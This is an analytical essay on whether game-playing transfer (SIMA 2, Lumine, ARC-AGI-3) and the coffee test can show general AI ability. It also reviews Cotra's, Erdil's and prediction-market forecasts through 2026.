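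For Game2Player, an AI agent adapted 568 browser games into training environments. Training on 307 hours of play from these games raised a model's average progress on GameWorld, a separate benchmark, from 30.0% to 53.1%. This is probably the clearest evidence that practising many games helps with others, although the training and test games are all browser games. The 53.1% counts partial progress, so it isn't comparable with the 55% of tasks that a new human player completed there.

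Another study trained a small model on just two or three browser games and tested it on two others. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 runs in one game and 24 of 30 in the other, compared with at most 19 and 12 for other methods. No method could complete the second task, which needed more than the 100 steps allowed, so partial progress is more informative. The trained model got much further than the best alternative in one game and about equally far in the other.

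### Thirty-seven hours against ten

None of these results directly measures how quickly an agent learns. Popular Science did compare learning speeds, giving 37 hours for a curiosity-driven agent (converted from four million keyboard interactions) and under ten for a person. Curiosity-driven training rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly, which encourages it to explore.

The article doesn't name the game or the original study. Four million interactions in 37 hours is 30 per second, which suggests one action for every frame of the game. Researchers often make an agent hold each action for four frames instead, in which case four million actions would take about 148 hours.

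The comparison also leaves out what people learned before they started. A 20-year-old has been awake for more than 100,000 hours, and Togelius and his co-authors point out that babies learn to recognise objects by 18 to 24 months just by living. A curiosity-driven agent typically starts with none of this experience. If we count all earlier experience, as Chollet's measure does, the person could be the less efficient learner. The ten hours are still the relevant number for predicting how soon a player will be good at a game released today.

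Agents like Lumine have a head start too, so comparing them with people is more informative. Lumine took 56 minutes to complete a part of Genshin Impact that it had trained on, while new players took 78 minutes and experts took 53. The experts had played the same part within the past week, so experience seems to save people about a third of their time. Lumine would presumably take about as long on its second attempt as on its first, because it doesn't retrain itself as it plays.

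### EVE Online as a test of memory

One aim of DeepMind's latest games project is learning during play. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) describe a partnership with Fenris Creations, the studio behind the space game EVE Online. Since 2003, thousands of players have shared the game's single universe, forming alliances, fighting wars and running an economy.

DeepMind wants agents that remember things for much longer than a model's input allows, plan over weeks or months, and learn continually, picking up new skills without losing old ones. SIMA 2 shows why continual learning is difficult. After its game training, it scored 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a maths test and nearly 20% lower on a science test, in relative terms. The SIMA Team considers this a minor loss, but if an agent lost as much with every new game, the losses would soon become a serious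 problem.

The research begins with an offline copy of EVE Online, which protects live players but also removes the human rivals and traders who make the game so unpredictable, unless the researchers simulate them. Later work will use EVE Frontier, a related game whose rules can change, so an agent will have to notice when its old knowledge is no longer true. Moufarek and Bolton's announcement of 21 August 2026 gives no results for agents playing any of these games.

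EVE Online is a good test of long memory but a poor test of novelty, because players have been writing about it for more than 20 years. A useful first result would be an agent that learns a trade route in one month, learns to fight in the next, and can still run the route afterward.

### What carries over between games

The most systematic evidence comes from a study, summarised by Luo and colleagues, that varied the amount of training data, the variety of game worlds and the size of the model in 120 combinations. More data improved play in the training games, while more variety helped in related games but did little for very different ones. Early in training, when the models were learning to use the controls, they improved at all kinds of games. Later, they improved only at the training games and similar ones.

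Similarity to the training games seems to matter more than the number of games. This fits NitroGen's large gains in combat and small gains in special mechanics, and it explains how Lumine did so well in Wuthering Waves after training on only one game. Training on existing games can still help with many new ones, because most new commercial games resemble older ones. Elden Ring, for example, has a lot in common with its studio's earlier Dark Souls games, and people who had played those had an advantage too.

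Finishing a long unseen game also requires deciding what to do next, and in these tests something else usually took care of that:

| Agent and unseen game | Length | What guided the agent |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 in ASKA and Minecraft | Short separate tasks | An instruction for each task |
| SIMA 2 in The Gunk, a story-driven adventure | The first 15 to 20 minutes | A person giving instructions |
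| Lumine in Wuthering Waves | 107 minutes | Quest markers and on-screen hints |
| Lumine in Honkai: Star Rail | 7 hours | Quest markers and on-screen hints |

An agent that usually succeeds at short tasks can still fail at long ones, as with the twelve steps of making coffee. At SIMA 2's 65% success rate in familiar games, an agent would complete ten instructions in a row only about 1% of the time without retries.

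A larger model could track failures and choose what to try next. In one experiment, the SIMA Team had Gemini Pro watch the recent video, write itself a summary and send instructions to SIMA 2, which controlled the character. Together they built a campfire by following a diagram. The same arrangement could let a slow but capable model such as Astra choose where to go in Elden Ring while a trained agent dodges attacks. Nobody seems to have published a test of this arrangement on a long, unfamiliar game.

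## What would a pass or a failure show?

A robot that made coffee in a stranger's house would show that it can make coffee there. Concluding that it has general ability requires a further argument, and concluding from a failure that it lacks general ability requires a different one. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other.

### Could a narrow system pass?

The argument from a pass, or sufficiency argument, has two premises:

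1. Only a system with general ability could make coffee in a stranger's house (or learn a large new game about as fast as a person).
2. This system has done it.

The argument that a pass shows general ability has two premises. The first is that any system that passes the test has general ability, and the second is that this system passed. Careful testers can establish the second, but the first is hard to defend, because people have been wrong before about which tasks require general ability.

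Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but couldn't play draughts, so its win didn't show general intelligence. In Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says that the programs that win at chess and Go can't go on to learn English. He also says that ARC Prize's own puzzles test learning within a narrow domain, so solving them doesn't amount to AGI. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. This supports Kamradt's caution, because a system built for one contest may well be good at little else, yet it scored far higher than the general-purpose model Claude Opus 5 had in July on a different set of hidden games.

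Defenders of the coffee test can reply that chess has fixed rules and a stranger's kitchen doesn't, so nobody could write a program for every kitchen by hand. But developers can also build a narrow system by training it. Suppose a company trains a robot in ten thousand kitchens, until it can handle moka pots, empty filter boxes and people who want decaf. The robot can make coffee in nearly every home it enters, but it can't do anything else. It would pass the test, so if such a robot is possible, premise 1 is false.

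It may not be possible to build a robot that passes the coffee test but can't do other chores, because coping with so many surprises might take enough common sense to do those too. For simple chores, however, the evidence suggests that a narrow robot can work. Figure's towel-folding model works in unseen homes, although the company didn't train it to make beds, and Physical Intelligence found that adding more training homes helped little after about 100. Making a coffee filter out of a paper towel is harder, and nobody has shown that practising a single chore can teach a robot to improvise like that.

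ARC Prize would reply that the robot's skill comes from the company's training data, which hides how well the robot can generalise. The robot would score lower on Chollet's measure for two reasons. If it practised for an hour in each kitchen, it had 10,000 hours of experience, about 250 times as much as a child who practises for a 40-hour week. The generalisation difficulty is also lower, because after 10,000 kitchens the next one is hardly new. A pass would therefore be much better evidence if the test limited practice, which Hall's rules don't do.

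Testers could also keep the task secret until the day of the test. A robot that can do only ten of 200 listed household chores, including making coffee, will pass if the testers always choose coffee. If they draw chores at random from the list, it has a 5% chance of managing one chore and about a one in 11,000 chance of managing three different chores in a row. How much a pass shows therefore depends heavily on what else the testers might have chosen. The coffee test varies only the home, while the new-game test varies the game itself, so passing the new-game test is better evidence of generality. But an agent trained on every earlier game in a genre might learn the next one quickly and still fail at games in any other genre.

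A third option is to require several very different abilities from one system. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes a forecasting question in which the first AGI must pass a Turing test, score at least 600 on the maths SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences and play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge without excessive training data. It must be a unified system, not four separate programs joined together. A specialised system could probably pass any one of these tests, but it is much harder to imagine one that could pass all four.

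### Must a general system pass?

The argument from a failure, or necessity argument, also has two premises:

1. Any system with general ability could make coffee in a stranger's house (or learn a large new game about as fast as a person).
2. This system can't.

If both premises are true, the system lacks general ability. But a person who can't use their hands is a counterexample to premise 1. They would fail Hall's test, which forbids physical help, yet nobody would doubt their general intelligence. The obvious fix is to judge the mind separately from the body, for example by letting the person direct someone else's hands, as Claude directed philh's in London. A robot's failure would then count against its general ability only if a skilled teleoperator could have made the coffee with the same hardware.

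*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves out physical skill. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Following a widely used theory of human intelligence, it divides this into ten domains, each worth 10%. It excludes movement and touch to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Gary Marcus, who dropped physical tasks from his bet with Brundage, is a co-author. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

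A robot that spills the coffee loses no points under this definition, though one that mistakes cocoa for coffee may lose some for visual processing. The definition covers far more of what Elden Ring requires, including working out rules, remembering places and procedures, and reacting quickly. Speed is worth only 10% of the score, but AGI requires 100%, so a general-purpose model that forgets what it learns, or is far too slow to dodge, falls short. Failing the new-game test would therefore be much more relevant to whether a system is AGI than failing the coffee test.

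Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to test abilities separately because a system may complete a broad task by compensating for a weakness. GPT-6 Astra did something like this when it played World of Warcraft without seeing the screen.

### Theorems and simple puzzles

Some models can solve problems that defeated mathematicians and still fail at things most people find easy. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, but did badly at small puzzle games. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one of these games. Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense older material.

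The model was the same in both cases. It would have been wrong to conclude from the official result that Sol couldn't learn the rules of that game, because the harness was discarding much of what Sol had worked out.

A failure can also come from poor vision rather than poor learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games to text, replacing the grids with short strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from the first half of 2026, cleared every level of all five. Leading models at that time were scoring around 0.5% on the hidden games in their original form. The text versions didn't reproduce the spatial parts of the puzzles exactly, so they may have been easier, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty was in seeing the grid.

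A robot that can't find the kettle fails the coffee test, even if it could explain how kettles work. This failure shows that the whole system can't make coffee, but not that the model inside lacks general ability, as the necessity argument concludes. Someone who accepts that argument could rightly reply that seeing is part of the job and that the robot is no use to the householder without it, but this is still a point about the whole system rather than the model.

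### Is there AGI while easy tasks still defeat machines?

Kamradt avoids this problem by how he defines AGI. In the Scientific American interview, he says that AGI will have arrived when, and only when, nobody can find a problem that people can solve and AI can't. This makes premise 1 true by definition, and proving theorems can't make up for failing in a kitchen. If physical tasks count, failing the coffee test is enough to show that AGI hasn't arrived.

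The phrase "humans can do" is ambiguous. Kamradt says that the average person scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, and that the combined answers of five to ten people include the right answer to every puzzle. A person who gets a third of the puzzles wrong is still generally intelligent, so a machine that fails some tasks people can do might be too. Machines can also do many things that humans can't, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. A fairer test would use only tasks that nearly everyone can do with a little practice. Making coffee would probably still qualify, but the hardest ARC puzzles might not.

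Tasks of this kind can also stop being useful quickly. When ARC Prize released its data on people playing ARC-AGI-3, it wrote "We do not yet have AGI" and called the data "the receipt". In March 2026, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper described the benchmark as the only one of its kind that AI hadn't yet mastered, as far as its authors knew. By November, the best score was 100%. ARC Prize still doesn't have to conclude that AGI has arrived. Under Kamradt's definition, any other task that people can do and machines can't is enough to show that it hasn't, so passing a single test proves almost nothing.

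Togelius and his co-authors make a more modest claim. According to NYU Tandon's summary, they argue that an AI that can't handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world, because the game is a controlled and simplified environment. That inference holds only if the game is easier in every way that matters, and Elden Ring isn't. A boss such as Margit may allow half a second for a response, so a model that takes 19 seconds would lose. The same model could still be good at office work such as spreadsheets, where that delay is acceptable.

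A failure is stronger evidence against general ability when the system fails because it doesn't learn. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) treats games as a stand-in for learning on the job, because both involve working something out from scratch. If a model makes the same mistake in its thirtieth playthrough as in its first, an employer has good reason to worry about how it would handle an unfamiliar job.

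### Andrew Ng's test with real work

In January 2026 the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed testing for AGI with work instead of coffee or games (Ng, 2026, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*). A judge designs several days of tasks for a machine or a skilled professional, who gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

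The judge doesn't reveal the tasks in advance. Ng argues that developers end up tuning their models to published tests, at least indirectly, and that any fixed test covers only a narrow part of intelligence.

Letting the judge choose any remote job avoids some of the problems with both arguments. A narrow system is unlikely to pass, and a general system doesn't need hands to do the work. But one pass covers only one job, and language models have presumably been trained on a lot of text about call centres. To test learning, the judge would have to invent a job with unfamiliar procedures, much as ARC Prize invents games.

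Ng and ARC Prize also disagree about what to measure. ARC Prize considers automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. Ng wants a test that matches what the public expects from AGI, a machine that can do most or all knowledge work. He would even welcome a contest that every system failed, because that result would reduce the hype.

### Why would a new type of game change forecasts?

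A test can be useful to forecasters if its result is more likely on one view of the future than on another, even if it doesn't prove that a system is general.

Habryka's *AI Timelines* (2023) is a written discussion between three forecasters about when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their median estimates were 4 years for Daniel Kokotajlo, 13 for Ajeya Cotra and 40 for Ege Erdil. Cotra asked Erdil whether he would change his forecast if an AI trained to learn new games, such as platformers and visual novels, could play its first shooter decently after about an hour. Erdil answered that he would probably move "substantially" towards her view.

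Erdil expected AI to be very good at some things and strangely bad at others, as when GPT-4 struggled with noughts and crosses. Weak transfer to unfamiliar tasks was one of his main reasons for thinking AI wouldn't soon transform the economy. An AI that learned a new type of game in an hour would undermine that reason.

Cotra had a different reason to care about skill transfer, which was its effect on her forecast. She noted that human brains evolved for lives such as hunting antelope, yet people use them to build rockets and run companies. She doubted that AI would soon transfer skills that far. She expected training to give systems strong coding instincts, like a grizzly bear's instinct for catching salmon. Such systems could still speed up AI research, but gaps in their abilities would cause delays. Very good transfer would remove many of those delays and bring her forecast closer to Kokotajlo's,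 though Kokotajlo thought AI research could speed up without it.

Playing a new game well wouldn't be enough to change Erdil's mind. Kokotajlo described an imaginary series of advances, and the others estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 after each one. In one, a bigger model could play board games and some video games decently on its first try, which raised Cotra's estimate from 37% to 50% but Erdil's only from 12% to 15%. The question of how similar the model's training games had been also came up, and the answer should matter a great deal to someone with Erdil's views.

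It is hard to say what would count as a new type of game for a model trained on much of the internet. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra says that testing transfer requires knowing what the AI trained on, which outsiders don't know. She also wants to know whether training on games and simulations helps with messier tasks, such as booking flights. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game* gave Cotra's imagined demonstration a 39% chance in April 2025, which had fallen to 26% by July.

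Cotra did shorten her forecast considerably, but for another reason. In a later review of the discussion, she explained that AI agents had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra published two predictions about games on Planned Obsolescence. She gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI could play Pokémon, or something similarly difficult, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The harness could give no more help than Claude's had, and developers couldn't train the model specially for the game. She gave about a 20% chance that AI could win Slay the Spire 2, which wasn't out yet, as often as a top player without having trained on guides.

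When Cotra scored her predictions on 13 August, AI had met the standard for Pokémon but not the one for Slay the Spire 2. By then, Planned Obsolescence described the Slay the Spire 2 standard as matching a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is more precise and probably easier than the January wording. Cotra judged that progress in games was a bit ahead of her expectations. Across all her categories, which also included mathematics and organising events, AI was reaching milestones roughly 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

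A success that forecasters already expect can't change their other beliefs much. If $H$ is some larger claim about AI and $E$ is the success, then

$$P(H \mid E) \le \frac{P(H)}{P(E)}$$

In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI could almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Learning that AI had met the Pokémon standard, which she had put at 80%, could have raised this to at most 12.5%. Learning the same about Slay the Spire 2 could have raised it to at most 50%. The real changes would probably be much smaller.

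Cotra also warns that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most real work. The coffee test has the same bias. A developer can describe a finished cup of coffee and train for it, but specifying everything involved in looking after a home is much harder.

She is interested in games because they show how much an agent can improve over several hours. She thinks the fairest way to compare it with a person is to measure how much computation each needs to reach the same level. Claude did better than a child at Pokémon by this measure, but the result depends heavily on her rough estimate of how much computation the child's brain does. Under that estimate, the model can use about 2,500 tokens for each second the child plays. If the estimate were 100 times too high, the model could use only 25 tokens per second, and a single screenshot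 can take far more than that. Her measure also doesn't count elapsed time, so a model could need less computation than a person and still be too slow to play Elden Ring without pauses.

### How the forecasts have moved

In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers gave 2026 as their median date for an AI that could play a random game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes. Alexander reports in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the median was 2032 when a survey repeated the question in 2022, so the date was still ten years away. Neither survey asked about coffee, but the date for folding laundry as well as the best humans moved almost as far, from around 2021 to 2027.

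Alexander suspects that many experts give a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem. In 2022 the experts predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although an AI had already reached that level in 2019. Their date of 2032 for random games therefore deserves little weight. The 2016 prediction hasn't come true either, since no published system appears to do this with randomly chosen games at normal speed.

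On Manifold, the prices for the two tests have moved in opposite directions. These are prices for Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games* and its question about the coffee test:

| Date | Random games in 2028 | Coffee test before 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | 65% | |
| 15 August 2025 | 59% | |
| 2 November 2025 | | 56% |
| 8 December 2025 | 57% | |
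| 8 March 2026 | 51% | |
| 19 April 2026 | 47% | |
| 9 May 2026 | | 73% |

The fall for random games looks odd during a period of rapid progress, but some fall is normal as a deadline approaches. If success is equally likely at any time, a probability $p$ with $T$ years left should become

$$1 - (1 - p)^{t/T}$$

when $t$ years are left and nothing has happened. Starting from Manifold's 65% in January 2025, this gives about 52% in April 2026, close to the actual 47%. Most of the fall could therefore be due to time passing. But if traders expected success mainly towards the end of the period, the price should have fallen less, and they really had become more pessimistic. Several comments on Manifold name fast 3D games as the main obstacle.

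By the same calculation, Manifold's probability for the coffee test should have fallen from 56% in November to about 50% by May, but it rose to 73%. Only 22 people had traded on the question, compared with 551 for random games, so a few optimists could have caused the rise. One commenter on Manifold argued that SIMA 2's progress in games should make people more confident about the coffee test, but that argument assumes that skill in virtual worlds carries over to robots.

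Estimates from other small markets on the coffee test are hard to reconcile. In April 2025, Manifold traders gave an 80% chance of a pass before 2030. Three months later, prices on Manifold's *In what year will a robot be created*, a market on the year of the first pass, implied only a 71% chance by the end of 2030, even though that deadline allows an extra year. Opinions may have changed in between, but with 14 traders in one market and 23 in the other, neither price is very reliable.

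Forecasters on Metaculus also became less optimistic about games during 2025. In August, their median forecast in Metaculus' *What will be the highest average score among a selected subset of VideoGameBench* (2025) was a score of 64% for January 2028. By November it had fallen to 48.5%, as listed alongside Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021). At that time, they expected an AI to win the puzzle game Portal 2 on its first run in May 2029.

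All these prices and estimates came before the main results of autumn 2026, when Figure's robot worked in 30 unfamiliar homes and GPT-6 Astra finished the first Portal.
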